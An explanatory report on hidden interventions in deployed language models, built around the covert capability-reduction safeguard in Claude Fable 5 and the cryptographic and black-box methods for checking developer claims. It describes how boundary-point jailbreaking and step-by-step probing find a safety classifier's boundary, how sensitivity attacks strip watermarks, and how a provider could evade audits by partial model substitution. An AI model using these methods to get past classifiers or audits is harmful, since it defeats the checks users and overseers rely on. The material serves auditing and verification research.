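# Checking what AI developers say about hidden changes to their models without exposing the method

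## Hidden changes to a deployed model and the tools for checking them

A hidden intervention is a change that a developer (the company that runs an AI model) makes to the deployed model or the software around it, and that users cannot see in the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others run their language models in data centres, so customers see only the text they send and the text they get back. This lets a company rewrite a customer's prompt, filter the reply, adjust the model's internal calculations, or leave a statistical watermark in the choice of words without the customer seeing the change.

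Companies also make claims about such changes, for instance that a filter affects one request in a thousand, or that no filter exists. They often want to keep the method secret, since a published filter is easier to evade. A verifier, meaning any user, researcher, auditor or regulator who checks the claim, then has to do so without seeing the method. Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools that do part of this job.

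### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement listed three areas in which automated checks would intercept requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those requests instead, and the user would be notified. Page 13 of the card described a fourth area, which the announcement left out. Requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, would get less effective answers, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

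Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but the original wording survives in posts from the same week. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted much of it on 10 June, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces all three paragraphs. Anthropic's examples of targeted work were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less well. The company would use "methods such as" modified prompts, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which the walk through the system below explains. Because of the words "such as", a reader could not tell whether Anthropic used one of the three techniques, all of them, or something else. Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1%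 of organisations. It expected minimal effect on the model's behaviour apart from the intended loss of skill at building frontier models.

Press accounts sometimes blurred the difference between weakening a model and swapping it for another. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the quoted passage expressly excludes. The difference matters to a verifier because a swapped model and a weakened one leave different traces.

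Objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-source researchers, former Anthropic staff and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible check there too.

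Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* dates the company's reversal to late on Wednesday 10 June. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Customers using the programming interface (API) would get a refusal with a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, whereas an invisible one could be narrow and be released quickly. Anthropic also warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more harmless requests.

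A changelog entry of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision, and section 1.5 now covers only the visible version. Little about the first version remains in the card beyond the phrase "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", in a passage on the model's welfare. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not raise apparent distress above the unmodified model's level. It does not report whether the reasoning failures were limited to the targeted kind of request, which is the most important information for checking the claim of minimal side effects. Frontier model development is still restricted. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, lists a narrow set of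 frontier model development tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback.

Nobody outside Anthropic could test the 0.03% figure, because Anthropic published nothing that would have let them count affected requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the card, mentions many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must have been much higher, but the people making those claims had no way to check it either.

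Fable 5 was unusual mainly because the developer announced the policy in advance. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026, users complained after Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. The same review argues that every AI company invisibly suppresses some outputs, such as sexual and violent material. Much of that suppression happens in training, before release. "Hidden intervention" refers only to what a developer does to a model already in service.

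### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 how to split the training of a large model across 512 chips. The developer's server first combines the question with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, and any files or search results. Software then divides this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number.

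A **classifier** is a smaller AI system that estimates how likely a request is to fall in a restricted area. According to Anthropic, the checks on Fable cover everything that enters the model, so a retrieved web page or an attached file can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. For cybersecurity, a probe that takes little compute examines the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate language model checks only what the probe flags. A classifier determines which requests the other changes apply to, but doesn't change any answers itself. A figure like 0.03% of traffic describes how often it triggers those changes.

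In **prompt modification**, software adds, deletes or rewrites text before the model processes it. For example, it might append "answer at the level of an introductory textbook and do not suggest optimisations" to the question about 512 chips. The user still sees the question as typed. This intervention takes the least work because the model itself doesn't change, and it can work well. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its sibling model Mythos 5.1 that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

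**Weights and adapters.** The model itself is a long chain of layers. Each layer multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, or matrices, and the entries in those matrices are the weights, which training sets. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. In the commonest form, low-rank adaptation, the server replaces a weight matrix *W* with

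*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *B* of 4,096 by 8 and an *A* of 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer could train such an adapter on mediocre answers about chip design. Because the adapter is small and separate, one machine can apply it to one customer's request and leave it out for the next.

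Models with the same weights can perform differently when deployed with different safeguards. Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5 to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of the Fable 5 trials, a safeguard switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. Because the switch was visible, Anthropic could count those trials and readers could make sense of the lower score. If it had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen a somewhat weaker model without knowing why.

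**Activations.** While the model processes a request, each token has at each layer a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a direction that the developer adds to that list to shift the model's behaviour. One common recipe runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. With two numbers in place of thousands, say that confident answers average (3, 1) and hesitant answers average (1, 2). The direction from confident to hesitant is then *v* = (−2, 1). During a real answer the server computes

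*h′ = h + αv*

where *h* is the current list and *α* sets the strength. If *h* is (2.8, 1.2) and *α* is 0.5, the result is (1.8, 1.7), roughly midway between the two averages. The later layers carry on from there, and the text tends to come out more hesitant. Neither the prompt nor the stored weights have changed, so someone who inspected only those would find nothing. The direction is seldom pure, either. The two sets of texts will differ in more than confidence, and the extra differences end up in *v* as well.

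**Token sampling.** The last layer produces a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

where *T*, the temperature, controls how far the choice concentrates on the top scores. Then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Take three candidate words, "fast", "quick" and "rapid", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the developer secretly adds 1 to the score of "quick", they become 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%. Some text watermarks do much the same for a selection of words that depends on a secret key, over hundreds of tokens. A reader who sees the word "quick" learns nothing from it, because the unaltered model would also have produced that word about a quarter of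 the time. This randomness is a large part of why a single answer says so little about any of the interventions.

**Output filter.** Classifiers can also check the answer as it is generated. Fable's help page distinguishes requests that a safeguard blocks before the first word from those it stops partway through the answer. A filter can cut an answer off, replace it, or pass the request to another model. In the current version of Fable, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Without the notice, the same filter would be a hidden intervention. The notice comes from the developer, so a user who doesn't get one must rely on the developer's claim that no filter was triggered.

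### Commitments, signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

Checks by a verifier can replace some of that trust, and most schemes for doing this use the same few building blocks.

A **hash commitment** fixes a secret without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, outputs 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose a developer wants to commit to a steering strength, a whole number from 1 to 100. Publishing the hash of the number alone would reveal it, since anyone could hash all hundred possibilities and compare. So the developer picks a long random string *r*, joins it to the number *m*, and publishes *c = H(r, m)*, which reveals nothing useful about *m*. If the developer later reveals *r*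 and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the number is the original one. The same method works for a watermark key, a filter or a full set of weights. It shows that the secret hasn't changed, but not that the developer used it.

A **digital signature** shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33, and get the remainder 4, which matches the message. With numbers this small, a forger could find the private key in moments. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, and the signer signs a hash of the message rather than the message itself.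 A developer can sign a false statement, but it cannot plausibly disown that statement later or show different customers different versions without leaving evidence.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual classroom example has one red ball, one green ball, and a verifier who cannot tell red from green. The prover wants to show that the colours differ without disclosing which ball is which. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but would have to guess if they were the same, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. This convinces the verifier, but she already knew the answer in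 each round, so she still cannot say which ball is red. Practical systems generate the random challenges with a hash function, so the prover can publish a single file that anyone can check later. For AI, the statement might be "this answer came from running the model behind commitment *c* on this question", with the weights kept secret. The prover must first express the whole computation in mathematical form, which for a large language model involves a great deal of arithmetic.

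**Attestation** relies on a chip instead of mathematics. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that runs code the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip holds a private signing key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash. A remote user sends a fresh random number and gets back a signed statement containing that number and the hash. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old reply. If the owner had changed a program that adds two numbers so that it added an extra 1 to every sum, the hash would not match the original program's. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, and someone must have examined the code so that the user knows what the program with that hash does. The statement covers only what runs inside the protected area,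 so the attestation would still be valid if an ordinary server rewrote every prompt before passing it to the program.

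## What developers claim and what it means to check a claim without the method

Anthropic's descriptions of its hidden safeguards and its text watermark contain five kinds of claims. Each kind needs different evidence, so a check that settles one may be useless for another.

### Five kinds of claim

A **presence claim** is a developer's claim that it applied a stated intervention to a given answer. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that every answer from future Claude models will contain a watermark. Where several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, a secret key and the few preceding words determine which one the model uses. Someone who holds the key can later test whether a text fits the pattern. Few people can run that test, because detection is in private preview for eligible organisations, including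 regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

A **scope claim** states what share or kind of requests an intervention acts on. The claim that Fable 5's original safeguard acted on 0.03% of traffic is about a share. Anthropic's watermark article makes a claim about a kind when it says the mark is sparser in factual passages and most code because the model has fewer words to choose between there. For example, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Checking a claim about a share requires counts of affected requests and of all requests, while checking one about a kind requires examples from inside and outside that kind.

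An **effect claim** is the claim that an intervention changes only what the developer says it changes. Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" from the Fable safeguard beyond the intended loss of skill, and says the watermark has no practical impact on quality or content. Testing such a claim requires comparing answers with and without the intervention, and usually only the developer can switch it off.

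A **uniformity claim** is the claim that every user is served by the same pipeline, which the developer has fixed in advance with a published commitment. Anthropic's nearest statement is looser, saying that the watermark applies worldwide and on every Claude product. The same page lists six older models whose output may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. Anthropic also explains in the revised system card that Fable 5's visible safeguards work differently in the chat apps than in the API. A useful uniformity claim therefore has to specify which users get which version.

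An **absence claim** is a claim that no undeclared intervention exists. Developers more often make narrower versions of it, and some of those are easy to check. Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters, which anyone can confirm by listing the character codes in an answer. It also says the watermark carries no identifying information, which is much harder to confirm. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which only show that a mark is there, from multi-bit watermarks, which carry a message such as the owner's identity. A reader could not tell the two apart by looking at the text. The general absence claim is even harder to confirm because it covers methods the verifier has never thought of.

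Other sentences from the two watermark pages and from Fable 5's launch, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* and Interconnects, can be sorted as follows.

| Anthropic's wording | Kind of claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "will not affect the vast majority of coding work" | Scope | A count of coding requests, affected and unaffected |
| "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" | Absence of one method | Signs of which model wrote the answer |
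| "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests" | Effect | Answers to the same requests with and without the intervention |
| "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" | Presence and absence | A record of fallbacks to set against the notices |
| "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all" | Scope | Session records |
| "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat" | Absence | The key and the code that applies it |
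| "Marking works everywhere you use Claude" | Presence and uniformity | A detector and samples from every product |

### Several claims in one sentence

The promise to inform users makes each notice a presence claim that a fallback took place. It also implies that an answer without a notice came from Fable 5 itself. A user can read the notices she gets but can't tell how many she should have received. At launch the promise covered only the three announced areas, so a customer would have been wrong to read it as a general absence claim. Anthropic's statement after the reversal, which Willison reproduces, extends the promise to frontier model development: "You will see this every time it happens."

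The sentence about 95% of sessions also makes an effect claim, that Fable 5's performance in sessions without a fallback was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5", the version with fewer safeguards. But the hidden safeguard, which weakened answers by design, never caused a fallback, so a session with a weakened answer could count among the 95%. Anthropic's claim could still be true on average. Suppose the unmodified model scores 88% on a test that mirrors ordinary traffic, and the safeguard ruins 0.03% of its answers completely. The score falls to about 87.97%, a change no benchmark would detect, but the claim would be false for a customer who received one of the ruined answers. Session records could confirm the 95%, but checking the effect claim would require answers to the affected requests with the safeguard on and off.

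Anthropic made two claims about scope, that the safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic and that this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures allow for a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all of the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. If they were large customers that sent 1% of all traffic, it would have affected 3%. Anthropic did not publish their share of traffic, so the estimate is compatible with both.

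### Three conditions for a successful check

A check of a claim about a secret method succeeds if true claims pass, false claims fail, and the verifier learns nothing useful about the method. Cryptographers call the corresponding properties of a proof completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. In practice, the first two hold with high probability rather than certainty.

A verifier can check the 0.03% claim by sampling a log. Suppose the developer logs a million requests, writing 1 where the intervention acted and 0 where it didn't, and publishes a separate commitment to each entry. The verifier picks 10,000 entries at random, and the developer opens their commitments. She should find about three 1s if the true rate is 0.03%, and about thirty if it is ten times higher. If she accepts the claim when she finds ten or fewer, a true claim will fail about once in 3,400 audits, and a claim that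 understates the rate tenfold will pass about once in 45,000.

The audit is weaker at keeping the method secret. If the verifier can match the entries to the requests, she has about three examples that triggered the intervention and thousands that didn't, which someone could use as a small training set to imitate the filter. The developer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the million committed entries add up to no more than 300. The verifier would then learn only that the total is within the limit.

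### The leak through the statement itself

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret behind a statement but not the statement itself. Suppose the developer attaches to an answer a perfect proof that a filter fired on it. The proof reveals none of the filter's weights or rules, but someone trying to evade the filter still learns that this wording triggered it.

Proofs for individual answers would let an attacker find the filter's boundary quickly. Suppose a blunt version of a request triggers the filter, a reworded version doesn't, and 64 small edits lead from one to the other. The attacker submits the version halfway along, keeps the half in which the outcome changes, and repeats. After six submissions, he has found one edit that takes the request across the boundary. Real attacks use the same kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking,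 a method the UK AI Security Institute published for getting past Anthropic's classifiers. It changes prompts step by step according to whether the classifier flags them, and it can find wordings that work across many requests.

Proving only the harmless cases doesn't keep the interventions hidden. If a developer attached a proof of "no intervention" to 99.97% of its answers, anyone could identify the rest by their missing proofs.

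Researchers on digital watermarks ran into this problem more than twenty years ago. In a sensitivity attack, someone repeatedly makes small changes to a marked file, checks whether a detector still finds the mark, and uses the results to learn how to remove it. Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001) warned that a public detection key makes such attacks more serious, because the attacker can run them without contacting the holder of the secret key. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi (2003), in *Watermark detection with zero-knowledge disclosure*, formally defined a way for the owner to prove that the mark is detectable without exposing the information that would let someone remove it. The attacker still learns from each check whether the mark was detected, however. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks* notes that earlier zero-knowledge detectors,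 which relied on a simple correlation with a secret sequence, were still open to sensitivity attacks.

A developer can limit the leak by proving a different claim or by restricting who may ask and how often. Scope claims are comparatively safe to prove because a monthly total tells an evader almost nothing useful. Presence claims are riskier because a customer and an evader each want to know the same thing about their own answers. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends that the owner of a secret key who offers public detection monitor requests for long runs of near-identical texts. Anthropic's limited preview of its detector restricts who may ask, so most users have to rely on the people who have access.

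### From the commitment to the user, and from the formal property to plain English

A valid proof may not show which model served the user. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a hash of the weights file would be identical for both. A proof that an answer came from those weights would hold for either model, even though the two behave differently when a request triggers a safeguard. The log in the audit has the same weakness. The commitments keep the entries from being changed later but don't show that they were true when the developer wrote them, so a company that weakened an answer and logged a 0 would pass. In both cases, the commitment alone doesn't show what served the user. That requires evidence tying the committed file or record to the computation that produced the answer.

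As evidence that its watermark does not affect quality, Anthropic cites two studies by Google DeepMind, which introduced the technique under the name SynthID-Text. In one, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some users of Gemini, its own AI model, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the other, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. These studies are decent evidence about SynthID-Text on Gemini, but Claude is a different model and uses what Anthropic calls "a version of" the approach. Anthropic's own internal tests are more relevant, but the article gives no sample sizes or scores for them.

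Another gap lies between a property that can be proved and the everyday word the developer uses for it. A developer could commit to a classifier and prove that it ran, unaltered, on every request. Few people would call the system safe on that basis alone, since the classifier might miss dangerous requests or block innocent ones. Understanding AI's article reports that the question "What is protein?", put to Fable 5 the day after its launch, triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. A proof that the classifier had run correctly would have been valid for that request too.

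A watermark could also satisfy a formal property and still change what users see. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness behind each choice of word, and compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice. A matching formal property would be that every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. If the model would choose "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, then 60% of keys give "overcast". But a developer uses a particular key, and with that key the same preceding words could lead to the same choice every time, unless the design prevents it. Someone who asks for ten drafts of one opening sentence might then get less variety than they would without the watermark, even though the formal property holds exactly. Anthropic reports that it saw no effect on creativity in testing, but the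 formal property doesn't guarantee that result.

"Minimal" has no formal meaning without a number. A developer could, for example, commit to a drop of less than half a percentage point on programming tasks unrelated to AI. The revised system card for Fable 5 has a similar problem with "narrowly". It says the classifiers narrowly target frontier model development, but a few lines later it says Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and still has to improve precision. Both statements can be true if "narrowly" describes the aim and "precision" describes the result, but a customer would care mainly about the result.

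### Whether safeguards should be secret

All of this assumes that the developer has good reason to hide the method. Three premises support this assumption, and they justify different amounts of secrecy.

One premise is that users can probe a safeguard they can see. Anthropic gave this as the reason Fable 5's original safeguard was invisible. It had also expected that safeguard to produce "very few false positives", or harmless requests flagged by mistake. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a visible trigger lets anyone test what the classifier catches, so the developer has to compensate by flagging a much wider range of requests, which affects harmless users too. The review estimates that Fable's visible safeguards, across all restricted areas, are triggered by roughly 5% of a typical user's queries.

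Boundary-point jailbreaking makes the premise credible, but it is less clear how much protection silence adds against a determined opponent. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* predicted that Chinese laboratories would need only hours to learn the pattern of weakened answers and would then treat them like refusals. Another commenter doubted this because someone who has never seen the model's full-strength answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with. The post also raises the question of why, if silence protects so well, Anthropic used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

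There is more technical support for the premise that publishing keys and detectors helps people remove or forge watermarks. Fernandez says that letting outsiders detect a watermark gives them information they can use against it, which he calls a conceptual problem of watermarking, and that secure public methods are very scarce. He is also uneasy about the alternative, in which the company that runs the model controls detection and is "both judge and jury".

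The third premise is trade secrecy. A competitor could copy a well-made prompt, adapter or classifier that the developer paid to create. This is a reason to keep the files private, but not to hide from a customer that an intervention affected her answer. Of the three premises, it is the easiest to reconcile with outside checks, because a developer can use a cryptographic commitment or a zero-knowledge proof without revealing the files.

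All three conflict with **Kerckhoffs's principle**, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 as a rule for military ciphers. The principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people handle a design for it to stay secret, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a new key costs almost nothing. Most civilian cryptography follows this rule.

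Watermarks can come close to it. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes KeyedLex, a text watermark in which everything is public except one random seed, which determines the contents of several word lists. The grammar of the previous sentence selects a list, and the software raises the model's scores for the words on it. Anyone can work out when the list changes, but a forger has to learn the lists' contents from watermarked text. For a related design with a secret key, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* calculates that an attacker would have to submit |V|^(1+h) tokens to a detection service to reconstruct every list by brute force, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1 and 125 trillion for h = 2, though a larger h can also make the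 watermark easier to destroy by editing. Someone who only wants to remove the watermark from a single text needs far fewer tokens.

The developer of a safety classifier wants to hide the boundary between requests that trigger it and requests that don't. A visible safeguard reveals a little of that boundary with every answer, and because similar requests tend to fall on the same side, each answer also gives evidence about requests like it. Changing a cipher key makes everything an enemy has learned about the old one worthless, but much of what an evader learned about a classifier may still apply after retraining, because the new version has to catch the same dangerous requests. So Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't show that a developer should announce every trigger, though it does suggest that a safeguard is fragile if it works only while nobody knows about it. Anthropic partly concedes this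 in its account, which presents invisibility as a way to launch before the robust version was ready.

The critics' best points are about how secrecy affects everyone else. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report a false positive they never see. When safeguards are visible, complaints have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. The protein question got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article, and Anthropic now offers a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form for flagged requests. Developers lose this feedback when a safeguard is silent. The post also warns that a developer could quietly widen a silent safeguard. Users might notice that the model had become generally worse, but they couldn't tell a broader filter from an ordinary decline in quality.

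*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the 0.03% figure doesn't capture all the harm, because if customers behind 3% of queries worry that the developer has sabotaged their answers, the damage extends far beyond the requests it altered. The review favors a visible downgrade, even on ten times as many requests. Anthropic eventually took the same position and told users they should have "visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

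That settled the matter for one safeguard, but a developer can also publish overall figures without announcing each trigger. A monthly count of triggers and an independent estimate of how many were mistakes would address the critics' worries about false positives and unannounced growth in the filter's use. These figures would help an evader very little compared with learning whether his last request triggered the filter.

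## What outsiders can learn by querying the model

A tester who gets no help from a developer can still send prompts, collect the answers and look for patterns. Researchers call this black-box testing, because the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. It requires no permission and can cost less than a dollar, so a scheme that requires the developer's cooperation has to offer something that querying can't.

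### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A few hundred answers can reveal much more about a model than one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text, one from the service and one from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs herself. She sends both the same prompts at the same temperature, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. This is easiest for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

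Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which both have the same token. Then

*MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]*

where *p* and *p′* are answers from the reference, *q* and *q′* are answers from the service, and *E* means the average. If the two distributions are the same, answers agree as often across the samples as within them, and the result is zero. Take one-word answers. Suppose the reference writes "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, while the service writes them 80% and 20% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.52, two service answers with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.68 − 1.12 = 0.08.

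Even two sets of answers from the same model differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the original, she concludes that the service differs from the reference, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Some of the models had a text watermark, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were rounded to save memory. The test detected the typical alteration in 77.4% of trials, though it did much worse when the rounding was slight. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through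 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. This matters for effect claims because it suggests that fine-tuning for one purpose tends to change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. A developer who applied a fine-tuned adapter to every request would therefore risk detection through ordinary prompts.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's version of one model) from nine companies selling access to four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

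The test doesn't show what caused a difference, which could be a hidden intervention, a software bug or an undisclosed setting. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by their answers to factual questions, likewise interprets a failed audit only as inconsistency with the reference under the tested conditions. A pass doesn't prove that a model is unchanged either. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test.

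Nobody outside Anthropic can run a reference copy of Claude. Gao and colleagues suggest using the service's earlier answers as the reference. This shows whether the service has changed since then, but not what the developer had already built in. A tester could also compare the answers two customers' accounts receive. This would directly check a claim that all customers get the same model, and it wouldn't require access to the weights.

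### Substituted models

These results come from services that weren't trying to fool anyone, as far as the testers knew. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a provider secretly serves a cheaper model and tries to avoid detection.

Several obvious checks failed. Asking a model for its name revealed at most the family and the developer, and a system prompt telling the model that it was Llama often changed the answer. Benchmarks hardly separated a model from its quantised version. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Earlier researchers had used text classifiers to tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy, but these did no better than chance on quantised models. The team also tried to remove randomness by having the model always choose its top-scoring token. Over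 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

The MMD test performed better, but a provider could evade it by sending only some requests to a quantised model. When the provider sent 20% of requests to one, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an honest provider. On smaller models, the test rarely detected quantisation even when every answer came from the quantised model. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and use the genuine model only for those.

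Swapping in an entirely different model is much easier to detect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test distinguished every pair of models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time. So Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" for frontier AI work is relatively easy to check. Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, was on public sale, so a tester could have collected its answers and compared them with the suspicious ones, but could not have done the same with a weakened Fable 5.

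Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, give a stronger signal than text. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, compared the full list of scores behind the probabilities. When they reran the same text through the same model in batches of different sizes, small rounding differences moved the scores by a total of at most about 11, while a single step of fine-tuning moved them by at least 471. But their method needs the provider to return every score. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

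Recent audits extend the comparison to other products. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools. When the list of possible choices is short, the statistic is the squared distance between two sets of frequencies, as in the "overcast" example, and enough samples will expose any difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. Its method detects substitution and estimates what share of requests the relay diverts, so an outsider can check at least one kind of scope claim. The tester must first fingerprint each model using a service she trusts.

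### Tests for a watermark

If a developer watermarks every answer, testers can collect plenty of data and may not need an unwatermarked copy of the model. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three common families of watermark, each of which leaves a different trace.

Red-green watermarks use a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a set of "green" tokens, then raise their scores. Earlier text doesn't affect which tokens are green. A test for these watermarks asks the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. The sentence starts with words like "I bought", followed by a repeated digit. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but that preference shouldn't depend much on the digit. If a particular digit shifts the preference in the same direction whichever verb opens the sentence,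 the model probably has a red-green watermark. The test uses ten verbs, nine digits and 100 answers for each combination, or 9,000 answers in total, for an estimated cost of less than $3 at OpenAI's November 2024 prices.

Fixed-sampling watermarks leave the scores alone and replace the random draws with a secret list of numbers, starting at a random place in the list for each answer. If the list has *n* starting places, one prompt can produce at most *n* different answers. The expected number of different answers after *m* queries is

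*n(1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ)*

If a marked model has 256 starting places, 1,000 queries should give about 251 different answers. If it has 2,048, they should give about 791. An unmarked model asked for the opening of a story should give 1,000 different answers. This test costs about 30 cents.

Cache-augmented watermarks switch off when the preceding few tokens have come up recently. To test for one, an outsider asks the model to choose between two fruits 75 times with the cache filled and 75 times after it has cleared, which costs about 10 cents in total. If the proportions differ, the cache has exposed the model's unwatermarked behaviour.

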